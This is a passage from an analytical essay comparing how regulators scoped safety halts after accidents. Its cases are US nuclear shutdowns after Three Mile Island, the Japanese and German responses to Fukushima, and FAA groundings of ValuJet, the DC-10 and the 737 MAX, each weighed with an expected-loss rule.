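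The NRC could easily decide which plants to halt, because it could list those that had used the program. Whether the halt was worthwhile is less clear. Under the earlier rule, *q* was 100% at all five plants, but *r*, the monthly chance of a repeat, depended on a record earthquake striking before the owners could strengthen the supports. The halt removed the output of some 4,000 megawatts of generating capacity. The NRC could not weigh that loss against the risk, because the law did not let it consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions (Associated Press, *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down*, Fort Myers News-Press, 1979). Reporting the bug also led to Beaver Valley's own shutdown, although four other plants stopped with it.

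After Three Mile Island, the NRC had much less information. Four days after the accident, before it had established the specific causes, it sent operators a bulletin, *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), which pointed to an "apparent generic applicability" at B&W reactors and possible lessons for others.

The NRC's staff also wavered over how many of the country's 72 licensed reactors to include. It first said that it should consider further action at all 71 light-water reactors. A spokesman then explained that the staff had meant only the 43 pressurized-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Sees Need For*, which reported the correction, put the number of B&W plants at nine. In the first week of April, the staff could have defended including any of these three groups.

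The NRC chose nine reactors to shut down. On 7 May the commissioners voted five to nil for orders shutting down Rancho Seco in California and the three Oconee units in South Carolina, which confirmed agreements the staff had reached with the owners (Chilk (1979), in *Affirmation Session 79-1*). In a similar order for Crystal River in Florida, the NRC explained that its staff had found Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) reactors "unusually sensitive" to certain disturbances that began in the secondary system, the separate loop of water that makes steam for the turbines. B&W's steam generators held relatively little water, so a loss of feedwater affected the reactor very quickly.

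The NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on July 18, 1979* (1979) shows that six companies owned the eight B&W reactors that had not melted. Five of those companies had played no part in the accident, but their reactors, unlike Hornbeck's boats in the Gulf, had something identifiable to fix. Rancho Seco stayed shut until its owner had made short-term changes, and on 27 June the NRC told the company it could resume operation.

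The shutdowns drew objections from both sides. According to the NRC's reply, the president of the Mississippi Power and Light Company complained to his congressman about the closing of the B&W plants. Opponents of nuclear power petitioned the commissioners because their May order let Oconee Units 1 and 2 keep running for a while after the other B&W reactors had stopped. The commissioners had heard that shutting all three units would leave the region short of electricity, but the petitioners submitted an analysis concluding that reserves were ample. It is odd that the commissioners were discussing this at all, since the agency was forbidden to consider economic effects.

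Other critics wanted every American reactor shut. Time's *Nixing Nukes* sided with the "cooler heads" who noted that most plants had relatively good safety records and that electricity demand soars in summer. The safety records were weak evidence, since Three Mile Island's owner could have claimed a clean one until 28 March. Meeting summer demand without the reactors would have been a real problem, but only until autumn.

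The NRC's investigators gave a more serious reason. They concluded, as Time's *Human error is to blame* reported, that the plant's equipment and emergency procedures would have prevented serious damage if the operators had not overridden them. The magazine thought this would comfort reactor designers, but it should not have comforted anyone running a reactor. If, as Derivan argues, the operators did what they were trained to do, crews at other pressurized-water plants might well do the same. The President's Commission also disagreed with the investigators about the procedures, and found those for a loss of coolant and for running the pressurizer inadequate.

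So the cause may have been shared by many more than nine reactors. Letting the others run was justified because the remedy was quick. Within days, the NRC could tell every crew in the country not to turn off emergency cooling just because the pressurizer looked full, and crews could learn this without shutting down their reactors. A month's shutdown would have reduced the risk of that mistake by little more than the instruction did. The B&W plants also needed changes to equipment and control systems, so it made more sense to stop them.

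The NRC did apply one measure to every manufacturer. It stopped issuing operating licences for new reactors, and did not grant another full-power licence until August 1980. Owners of finished plants paid interest on reactors that earned nothing, but the NRC could ask for changes before a core became radioactive, when they were cheapest to make. The agency was also short of staff. It apologised to the Mississippi congressman for its slow reply, saying it had had to rearrange its staff and priorities because of the accident, orders to other plants and several investigations. As with the clean-up fleet in the Gulf, this strain was a reason to limit new risks from any source.

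The company that had the accident faced the longest halt. Three Mile Island's other reactor, Unit 1, was undamaged and was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident. The NRC kept it shut for more than six years while considering, among other things, whether the owner was competent to run it. The other owners of B&W reactors could restart within months by changing equipment, but doubts about a company's management take much longer to resolve.

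After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators and owners mostly stopped reactors one by one. According to *Nuclear Tightrope* (2006), 38 reactors shut for at least a year in the 27 years after the accident, seven of them twice, to restore safety margins. Most of these outages followed a general decline in the plant rather than the failure of a single part. *Nuclear Tightrope* presents this as proof of widespread neglect. The outages are also some evidence that bad plants were being shut down before they had accidents, although the length of the outages suggests that the shutdowns came late.

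### Hostages of each other

By the end of 1979, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose peer inspections the first section described. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses from its members, works out which ones matter to other plants, and warns those plants. Nobody had done this after Davis-Besse.

The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, which draws on more than a hundred interviews and gives a dismal picture of the industry's safety practices before 1979. The title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island. Another meltdown anywhere might turn the public and Congress against every reactor, so each company's investment depended on the worst-run plant in the country. Rees calls the system they built "communitarian regulation", meaning that members of an industry hold one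 another to common standards because they share a fate, and he considers it remarkably effective.

The prospect of an industry-wide halt made the companies hostages of one another, although no such halt occurred. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, the accident "failed to curtail" the industry's operations. But the nine B&W shutdowns and the licensing pause were enough to make an industry-wide halt believable.

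Two other conditions helped. American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so a company lost no customers by teaching its neighbour to run a reactor better. The utilities' mutual insurer also considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so utilities with badly rated plants paid more, which answers Miceli's worry about shared insurance.

INPO's reports are confidential. This encourages frank reporting, but outsiders have little besides the industry's word that the system works. INPO complained for years to the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about how it ran the plant, without much result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the chief executive soon left. Peer pressure apparently needed a government shutdown to be effective.

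It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements, which taught activists to find faults in particular plants, and the stricter regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. It argues that a Republican Congress then weakened enforcement in the 1990s. Because self-policing and stricter regulation began together, we cannot separate their effects by studying one industry's history. Rees's interviews are good evidence that managers felt responsible for one another's plants, but weaker evidence that this alone made the plants safer.

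### Fukushima and three national responses

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down over the next few days.

None of Japan's 54 reactors was running by May 2012, although the country never ordered them all to stop. Japanese reactors have to shut for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after the Fukushima accident the authorities and local governments stopped letting them restart once an inspection was over. The reactors therefore shut down one at a time. Two at the Ohi plant restarted in summer 2012 and ran for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015.

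The result was an industry-wide halt that took more than a year to complete. Reactors due for inspection in spring 2011 stopped almost at once, while others ran for another year, regardless of how dangerous they were. Because no single order imposed the halt, nobody had to defend its scope in court, as Salazar did in Hornbeck v. Salazar. The halt also could not end until a new regulator had written new standards, which took until July 2013.

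The argument for halting every operator was stronger in Japan than in the other two countries. In 2012 an investigation by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the plant's owner, the government and the regulators. If that was right, the same cause was present across the industry. Passing an inspection by a captured regulator would also have been as weak a sign of safety as passing MMS's inspections was in the Gulf.

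The United States kept its reactors running after Fukushima. An NRC task force reported in July 2011 that their continued operation posed no imminent risk, and the commission issued three orders in March 2012. Two applied to every reactor, one requiring portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power and the other requiring better gauges in spent fuel pools. The third required stronger vents, but only at boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima. Operators had until the end of 2016 to finish most of the work.

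The main objection to letting reactors run while they are upgraded is that the upgrades may never be finished. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of them "resolved" as far back as 1978. One concerned the emergency sump, which collects leaked cooling water so that pumps can send it back to the reactor. The sump issue had come up again four times in the eleven years since the NRC declared it resolved.

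An owner whose reactor must stay shut until it complies has a reason to hurry, while an owner whose reactor can keep running until a deadline has a reason to ask for more time. POGO's figures long predate Fukushima, and the operators did install most of the equipment the 2012 orders required. But in 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop a requirement that plants protect this equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes identified in the plants' own post-Fukushima studies.

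### The German order and the Biblis rulings

After the Fukushima accident, Germany chose which reactors to halt by their age. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors only a few months earlier, but within days of the accident she announced a three-month closure of the units that had started up in or before 1980. Between 16 and 18 March 2011, state authorities ordered the operators of six reactors to stop them or not to restart them (Bundestag's *Zur Rolle der Bundesregierung bei der vorübergehenden Abschaltung deutscher Alt-Atomkraftwerke*). Two more, which were already out of service, stayed off.

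Two of the six were Biblis A and B in Hesse, owned by the energy company RWE. German states supervise reactors on the federal government's behalf, so the order had to come from Hesse's environment ministry. According to Wieland (2014), a law professor, the federal environment ministry wrote to the states on 16 March asking them all to act in the same way. The letter named the paragraph of the Atomic Energy Act to rely on and supplied the reasons the states should give. Hesse issued its orders two days later. It skipped the formal hearing that administrative law normally requires, on the ground that RWE already knew the main points and had commented on them in the media.

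Germany's Atomic Energy Act allows a temporary shutdown under conditions that the German parliament's research service reviewed that spring (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2011). The authority must substantiate an unlawful condition at the plant or a danger from it, examine the individual case, and then use its own discretion in deciding what to do. Shutting down reactors selected by start-up date doesn't easily meet these conditions.

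RWE sued, and on 27 February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court ruled that both orders had been unlawful (Dorn (2013), in *Moratorium für Atomkraftwerk Biblis vom März 2011 war rechtswidrig*). Its grounds included that the ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing and had not properly exercised its discretion, having in effect signed a decision made in Berlin. Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules* puts the finding more bluntly, saying that the ministry had no legal grounds for the order. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeals in a decision dated 20 December 2013. Gärditz's commentary on that decision, *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*, calls the moratorium hasty.

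World Nuclear News points out in *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* that the government had decided without consulting independent regulatory advisers about the plants' safety. That is an industry outlet, but Hesse's own records are almost as critical. The contents list of a later report by the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, includes one heading on the lack of substantive coordination with the state ministry and another stating that the events in Japan were not directly transferable to Biblis.

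Biblis stands on the Rhine, where there are no tsunamis. Its age was a reasonable proxy for weaker design, since older reactors generally have less protection against outside events, but it was a poor guide to whether the plant was exposed to what went wrong in Japan. The government's reactor safety commission used the three months to review all 17 plants and reported in May that they were better protected against floods and loss of power than Fukushima had been. By the information test, that finding should have narrowed the halt.

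On 30 May 2011, before the three-month halt ended, the German government decided that the eight reactors would never restart. RWE's Biblis plant lost its right to operate when the amended Atomic Energy Act took effect on 6 August (Hessischer Landtag's *Rückbau des Atomkraftwerkes Biblis*). The March order had an end date but no restart condition, so RWE could not have qualified to resume even if it had fixed every fault that inspectors found.

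The court's ruling therefore came too late to affect the reactors. ZNER's *Editorial* (2013) explains that RWE first had to persuade the judges that it still had a legitimate interest in a verdict on an expired order. World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* reports that RWE had shut Biblis A immediately. It did so even though Hesse had not made the order immediately enforceable, and it left the unit off when the three months ended. The company presumably saw little point in defying a government that was about to decide the future of all its reactors. Because it complied, the courts never had to decide quickly, unlike Feldman.

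The halt, ordered in three days, led to a decade of litigation. Opposition members of Hesse's parliament warned that RWE might now sue the state for damages (Schmitt, Gremmels and colleagues, in *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*). In a separate dispute, the companies challenged the compensation rules for the permanent phase-out in the constitutional court, which ruled in September 2020, according to the federal environment ministry's (BMUV) draft of a later amendment. The government settled with them in 2021 for about €2.4 billion.

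### What idle reactors cost

The NRC could not count the cost of replacement power in 1979, but economists have since tried to do so for Japan and Germany in two studies. Both find that the halts caused deaths.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, found that electricity became more expensive in Japan when fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the researchers could compare regions. People used less electricity in response, and more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects the old and the sick. An early version of the paper estimated about 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. It compared this with roughly 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and concluded that stopping the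 reactors had killed more people than the accident.

That comparison doesn't settle whether Japan was right to shut down its other reactors, because the people who died in the evacuation would have died whether or not those reactors kept running. That depends on whether the halt prevented more deaths, by avoiding a second accident, than it caused. Nobody knows how many it prevented. If the number was close to zero, the halt did more harm than good even if it caused only a hundred deaths.

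The cause is also open to some doubt. Imported fuel was expensive in those years and the yen later fell, which would have raised electricity prices somewhat even with the reactors running. The government also asked people to save electricity, so some would have turned the heating down regardless of price. Comparing regions partly addresses this, since fuel prices and national appeals affected all of them. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any deaths from the smoke of burning more fossil fuel.

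Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimate that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths due to local air pollution. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how each power plant responds to demand, prices and other market conditions, then compared actual output with the model's estimate of output had the reactors stayed open. The data run from 2010 to 2019, according to emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary by one of the researchers.

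The figure people usually quote is older and exceeds even the top of the published range. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took it from the working paper, which estimated about $12 billion in costs and 1,100 additional deaths a year. The published range is the better one to cite, and its width suggests how much the estimate depends on assumptions about how deadly the pollution is and what a life is worth in euros.

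Defenders of Germany's phase-out could argue that some of the oldest reactors would soon have closed anyway. A 2002 law had limited how much each could generate, and the extension that lifted those limits was only months old in March 2011. Assuming that more of these reactors would have closed lowers the estimated cost of the halt. Defenders could also say that relieving the public's fear of reactors was worthwhile in itself. Jarvis and colleagues treat that fear as partly a bias, and argue that the phase-out makes sense only if policymakers greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident.

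The earlier rule allows a rough check of that claim. Spreading the published cost range over the 12 gigawatts of capacity that emLab counts as closed gives about €25 million to €67 million a month for a reactor the size of Biblis A. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, or about €180 billion. When *L* is that amount, idling the reactor is worthwhile only if it would otherwise have an accident like Fukushima at least once in 600 years of running, using the lower monthly cost, or once in about 225 years, using the higher.

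By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and four reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, had released large amounts of radioactivity, or one for about every 3,600 reactor-years. The German reactors would have had to be 6 to 16 times as dangerous as the average reactor to justify keeping them off. An average reactor should run even if the Japanese estimate is four times too low.

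A short halt is much easier to justify on the same figures. Three months would have cost roughly €75 million to €200 million per reactor. In mid-March 2011, with three reactors melting down and the causes still unclear, a careful official could have believed that the danger at an old German plant was ten times the average. That belief would have been hard to hold after the safety commission reported in May, when the government decided to keep the reactors shut for good.

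## Aircraft groundings by airline and by model

After every serious crash, aviation regulators have to answer a version of Judge Feldman's question, whether all airplanes are a danger because one was. They usually ground only the aircraft that share the suspected fault. This has worked well for faulty parts but less well for problems with how people worked.

In the United States, the FAA certifies both aircraft and airlines and can ground either. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents but can only make recommendations. In its reports, it often faults the FAA as well as other parties.

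### ValuJet and the oxygen generators

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet was a young low-fare airline that contracted out its heavy maintenance. The fire started in cargo that one of the airline's contractors, SabreTech, had packed.

The cargo included chemical oxygen generators, which supply the masks above passengers' seats through a reaction that gives off intense heat. According to AVweb's *Close-Up*, SabreTech's maintenance crews did not fit the required safety caps, and a stock clerk labelled the generators "empty" without understanding the danger. SabreTech then handed them to ValuJet as ordinary company freight. They went into a class D hold, which had no smoke detectors or extinguishers because its designers expected a fire to go out for lack of oxygen, but a burning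 generator produces its own oxygen.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) gave three probable causes. SabreTech failed to package and identify the oxygen generators properly, ValuJet failed to oversee its contractors, and the FAA had never required fire detection and suppression in class D holds. The NTSB also criticized the FAA for its weak response to earlier generator fires. Lopez, an aviation journalist, quotes the NTSB's chairman describing "failure up and down the line", from federal regulators to the shop floor.

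Each of these causes suggests a different scope for the halt. SabreTech's carelessness endangered any airline that used it, ValuJet's poor oversight endangered ValuJet's passengers, and the holds were a danger on every airline that had them. The FAA stopped only ValuJet, which agreed on 17 June, in a negotiated settlement called a consent order, to stop flying. To fly again, it had to satisfy the FAA that it could maintain its aircraft and supervise its contractors, and the Department of Transportation had to find it fit to operate. It resumed on 30 September with a much smaller fleet. The next year it merged with AirTran and took that airline's name.

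The FAA had good reason to single out ValuJet, because it was already concerned about the airline before the crash. In February 1996 an internal FAA report suggested considering whether ValuJet should be recertified, and a 120-day special inspection of the airline was still under way when Flight 592 crashed. This evidence concerned ValuJet's management, and nothing suggested that other airlines flying the same type of DC-9 shared its problems with contractors.

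Regulators dealt with the wider causes in other ways. Within two weeks of the crash, the government banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft. The ban applied across the industry but grounded no aircraft. Aircraft with class D holds kept flying, and in 1998 the FAA gave airlines three years to install detectors and extinguishers in those holds. The ban had removed the most dangerous cargo with little disruption, which makes the slow timetable easier to defend. The FAA's delay before the crash is harder to excuse, because the NTSB had recommended changes to these holds after a fire in 1988.

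### The DC-10 and the forklift

American Airlines Flight 191, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, was taking off from Chicago on 25 May 1979 when its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore away. The break cut hydraulic lines, and the left wing's slats retracted. Slats are movable panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The break also cut power to the system that would have warned the pilots of a stall. They followed the standard procedure for a failed engine, which slowed the aircraft until the left wing stalled. All 271 people on board and two on the ground died.

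The FAA repeatedly changed the scope of its response over nine days, as Judge Roger Robb later described in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981). On 28 May it told airlines to inspect the pylons. The next day, after inspectors found cracks and other defects, it grounded all US DC-10s until they passed a more thorough inspection. By 2 June the NTSB had noticed that the cracks appeared after a particular maintenance method, and the FAA's next order covered only aircraft whose engines and pylons had previously been removed. On 6 June the FAA suspended the design approval for every DC-10 and barred foreign ones from US airspace.

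The suspect method was a shortcut for a required replacement of some pylon bearings. McDonnell Douglas told airlines to remove the engine first and then the pylon. American's engineers found that lowering both together on a forklift would save about 200 man-hours per aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979). It also reduced the number of lines and cables to disconnect from 79 to 27. But the engine and pylon together weighed more than 13,000 pounds, compared with less than 1,900 for the pylon alone, and the fittings had almost no clearance. A small slip, or a slight sag as the forklift lost hydraulic pressure, could crack the top of the pylon's rear bulkhead. American had done this work on the crashed aircraft about eight weeks before the accident.

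American had mentioned the plan to a McDonnell Douglas representative, who testified that he warned the airline that the company "would not encourage this procedure". The manufacturer had no power to forbid it, and American did not need the FAA's permission.

FAA administrator Langhorne Bond was under pressure to do more. An airline passengers' association sued to have every DC-10 grounded, and Judge Aubrey Robinson agreed, but he postponed his order for a hearing. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* quotes him as reasoning that passengers could suffer irreparable damage, while "all the airlines lose is money". Feldman took nearly the opposite view in 2010, treating lost business as harm that money could not repair.

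Bond made his decision before the hearing. On 5 June the FAA confirmed cracks in two American DC-10s that had already passed inspection, and it believed no forklift had been used on them. If so, the fault might be in the design, and grounding only the aircraft serviced with forklifts would leave dangerous ones flying. Bond said the discovery had raised his estimate to "a sufficient likelihood of risk" in the whole engine and pylon assembly. But when the FAA reviewed the maintenance reports, it found that maintenance had caused those cracks too.

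In hindsight, the evidence that persuaded Bond to ground the whole fleet supported the narrower halt. According to the NTSB's *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (1979), a reprint of its analysis, American and Continental had done the same work on all six other aircraft with these cracks. A third airline had lowered the engine and pylon together without damaging anything, apparently by a different method. Inspectors found no fatigue damage in any of the fleet's rear bulkheads. Airlines that followed the manufacturer's instructions probably had almost no chance of repeating the accident in the same way.

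The FAA could not easily have known which airlines used forklifts. Its principal inspector for American's maintenance base learned about the forklifts on 30 May, five days after the crash. His office had earlier asked American to send only the cover sheets of its engineering orders, without the technical details. The first inspections had also missed the cracks in two aircraft, so passing one was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A halt limited to airlines that used forklifts would have depended on these inspections and on the airlines' own records.

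Other faults had nothing to do with forklifts. Inspectors found 31 aircraft with loose, failed or missing pylon fasteners, and a United Airlines DC-10 had cracks that the NTSB thought probably came from production problems at McDonnell Douglas. Every DC-10 had the same weakness in its stall warning system. None of these faults had caused a crash on its own, but in the first week of June it was reasonable to doubt the whole pylon.

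Keeping the DC-10 grounded was less reasonable a month later. Officials from 14 countries met airlines in Zurich on 18 June and approved an inspection programme. Britain let its DC-10s fly again the next day, and other European countries did much the same. The FAA kept American DC-10s on the ground, and foreign ones out of the country, until 13 July. By then, European DC-10s had been flying for more than three weeks. That is too short a time to prove much about safety, but it suggests that the FAA could have worked out its inspection rules sooner.

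British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and other airlines challenged the FAA's ban on foreign DC-10s and won in 1981. The Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, requires countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates if they meet minimum standards. The court held that the treaty lets a country close its airspace when conditions on the ground make entry dangerous, but not "because of doubts about the airworthiness of particular foreign aircraft" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban*). The ruling settled who may judge a foreign aircraft's airworthiness but did not decide whether the FAA had judged the DC-10 correctly.

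The conditions for resuming flights matched the cause better than the grounding had. Before flying again, each aircraft needed a pylon inspection and a stall warning system that took information from both wings. Further pylon checks were required at intervals as short as 100 flying hours. The FAA also declared that installing the engine and pylon as one unit would make an aircraft unairworthy, which did not affect airlines that had never used that shortcut.

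### The 737 MAX and the 15 projected crashes

The 737 MAX had flight control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 7 November the FAA issued a directive on how crews should respond. On 3 December, according to FlightGlobal, the agency finished the risk analysis mentioned in the first section.

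Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the full forecast as 15.4 fatal accidents in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years. The public learned of the forecast only a year later, at a House hearing. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft, and said that similar analyses of other models had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. That comparison means little without the sizes of the other fleets, because a smaller fleet with the same fault will have fewer crashes.

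The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes covers decades of flying, so it is a weaker reason to ground the fleet at once than it first appears. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 45 years, they would log 216,000 aircraft-years, or about 14,000 for each crash. Roll Call (2019) described the 4,800 jets as already in service, but Boeing had delivered only about 330 by the end of 2018. At the FAA's rate, 330 aircraft would have one such crash in about 42 years. The chance of another between 3 December and 10 March, when the second crash happened, would be less than 1%. If each aircraft flew for only half of the 45 years, the chance would still be under 2%.

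Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) expressed the same estimate as a fatal crash every two or three years. That rate is an average over the fleet's whole life, and Boeing had not yet built most of the planes.

Under the *q* × *r* × *L* rule from the first section, the FAA's own numbers justified letting the 737 MAX fleet fly while Boeing worked on a fix. Every MAX had the same software, so *q* was 100%. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a crash that kills 180 people is a loss of about $2 billion. At one crash per 14,000 aircraft-years, the expected loss from flying one aircraft for another month is about $12,000, and keeping a 737 idle for that month costs far more.

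The FAA's numbers were wrong, and some of the evidence against them was available in December. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. If the estimate of 15.4 crashes assumed this, the FAA was expecting about 1,540 malfunctions over the life of the fleet, with 1 in 100 causing a crash. If half the crews had failed, the same number of malfunctions would have caused about 770 crashes.

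Two crews had faced the malfunction by then, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed the next day. Neither crew had the directive, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it had very little evidence that 99% of them would. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the groundings, told the House committee that the agency had believed the directive was enough (AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019)).

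An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. It was the second MAX crash in only about 300 aircraft-years of flying, or roughly one per 150 aircraft-years, about 90 times the FAA's rate. With only two crashes, the true rate could have been several times lower. But at one crash per 150 aircraft-years, the expected loss is about $1.1 million per aircraft per month, at least comparable to the cost of keeping a new jet idle.

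China's regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March, and Indonesia did the same that day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said it saw no basis for grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data that showed similarities between the two crashed flights. The FAA grounded the fleet a few hours later, citing evidence from the crash site and the same kind of satellite data.

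The FAA was waiting for evidence that the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had a shared cause, while other regulators thought two crashes of a new model within five months were enough to ground it. The crash rate alone supports the other regulators' decision. That decision was probably also easier for them because they didn't have to admit that an aircraft they had certified was dangerous.

Britain and the EU also closed their airspace to MAX aircraft registered elsewhere. An American court had faulted the FAA for a similar 1979 ban, which the British government had opposed in a brief.

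The FAA's halt lasted 20 months. Under the directive of November 2020, Boeing's new software had to compare both sensors, act only once each time the aircraft pitched up too far, and let the pilots overpower it. Airlines had to separate some of the wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Their pilots had to train in a simulator, which the MAX had not originally required. European regulators lifted their ban in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023, nearly four years after stopping them.

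### The 737-9 door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a longer version of the MAX, as the plane climbed through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an extra emergency exit that planes with fewer seats do not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

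The day after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, before anyone knew the cause, the FAA grounded the 171 aircraft of that model that had a plug. It let those with a working exit in the same place keep flying. The older 737-900ER had a plug of the same design, but the FAA only recommended that airlines inspect it. Those aircraft had flown for years without losing a plug, which was fair evidence that the design alone was not the problem.

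Investigators later confirmed that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug to make a repair and that nobody put back the four bolts that held it in place (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Only certain technicians were supposed to open or close the plugs, and none of them was at work when this one was closed. Nobody documented the job, so no inspector checked it (NTSB, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*).

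Because nobody had recorded the work, Boeing could not list the aircraft with missing bolts, so the airlines had to inspect their planes. Missing bolts are much easier to detect than hairline cracks or poor management of a maintenance department. The FAA approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and the first aircraft returned to passenger service within days.

On the same day, the FAA told Boeing that it could not build more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until the agency was satisfied with Boeing's quality control. The limit stayed at 38 until October 2025, when the FAA raised it to 42. It applied only to Boeing, which had made the mistake, and its main competitor, Airbus, remained free to expand. The grounding dealt with aircraft already in service, but airline inspections could not correct poor work at Boeing's factory.

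Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News. The NTSB also recommended a redesigned plug for new aircraft and a retrofit for those in service, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. It had found a similar weakness in the DC-10, whose pylon attachment it called unnecessarily vulnerable to maintenance damage. In both aircraft, human error caused the accident, but the design made the error more dangerous than it had to be.

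### What makes a class-wide halt possible

The FAA could define these halts quickly because aircraft are already classified by design. Every DC-10 was built under one type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design, so suspending that certificate grounded all of them. Regulators also know which designs were developed from earlier ones. In November 2025 a UPS MD-11 lost an engine on take-off and crashed, and investigators found fatigue cracks in the fitting that held the pylon to the wing (One Mile at a Time's *NTSB Finds Evidence Of Fatigue Cracks In Fatal UPS MD-11 Crash*). The FAA grounded the MD-11 and, within days, the DC-10, the earlier model from which McDonnell Douglas had developed the MD-11.

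Regulators can also trace each aircraft through its registration number and operator, so the FAA can send an order to everyone affected within hours. The July 1979 directives required airlines to report inspection results by registration number within 24 hours. Reports like these let a regulator revise *q* for a whole fleet in days, whereas Salazar was still collecting basic facts about blowout preventers three months after the Macondo blowout.

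The DC-10 case exposed gaps in the reporting rules. Continental had cracked two bulkheads with its own forklift procedure, in December 1978 and February 1979, and repaired them without telling the FAA because no rule required it to. McDonnell Douglas knew about both incidents, but a rule exempted it from reporting damage caused by improper maintenance. It did not question why the same part had broken twice in much the same way.

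The manufacturer described the first crack in a circular to airlines in January 1979, alongside a lightning strike and an injury to a flight attendant in a galley lift. The circular did not explain how the procedure had caused the damage. Although it was issued months before the accident, the people responsible for pylons at American never saw it, just as the engineer's memorandum after Davis-Besse did not reach the people who needed it. The NTSB called the reporting rules seriously deficient and wanted airlines to report any damage to important structural parts, whatever the cause.

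An independent investigator matters because the regulator may be part of the cause. The NTSB found fault with the FAA's supervision in the DC-10, ValuJet and door plug cases, and the FAA would have had little reason to look for those faults itself. Speed matters too. The NTSB recommended the first pylon inspections within three days of the Chicago crash and linked the cracks to the maintenance shortcut within eight. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, the FAA did not share its risk analysis, so other countries had to decide about the MAX without seeing its estimate of 15.4 fatal accidents or its doubtful assumption about how pilots would respond.

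It is much easier to identify aircraft that share a part than airlines that share a practice. Nobody kept a register of airlines that used forklifts or failed to supervise their contractors. When the fault is a practice, the FAA has to choose between grounding one airline it already distrusts, as with ValuJet, and grounding a whole model because it can't tell which other airlines are involved, as with the DC-10.

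### Who paid

Airlines that had always followed McDonnell Douglas's instructions lost five weeks of DC-10 flying in early summer 1979. American and Continental were mainly at fault, but they had no contracts with those airlines and no obvious duty to compensate them. Bond said he knew the grounding could harm the manufacturer, the airlines and rerouted passengers.

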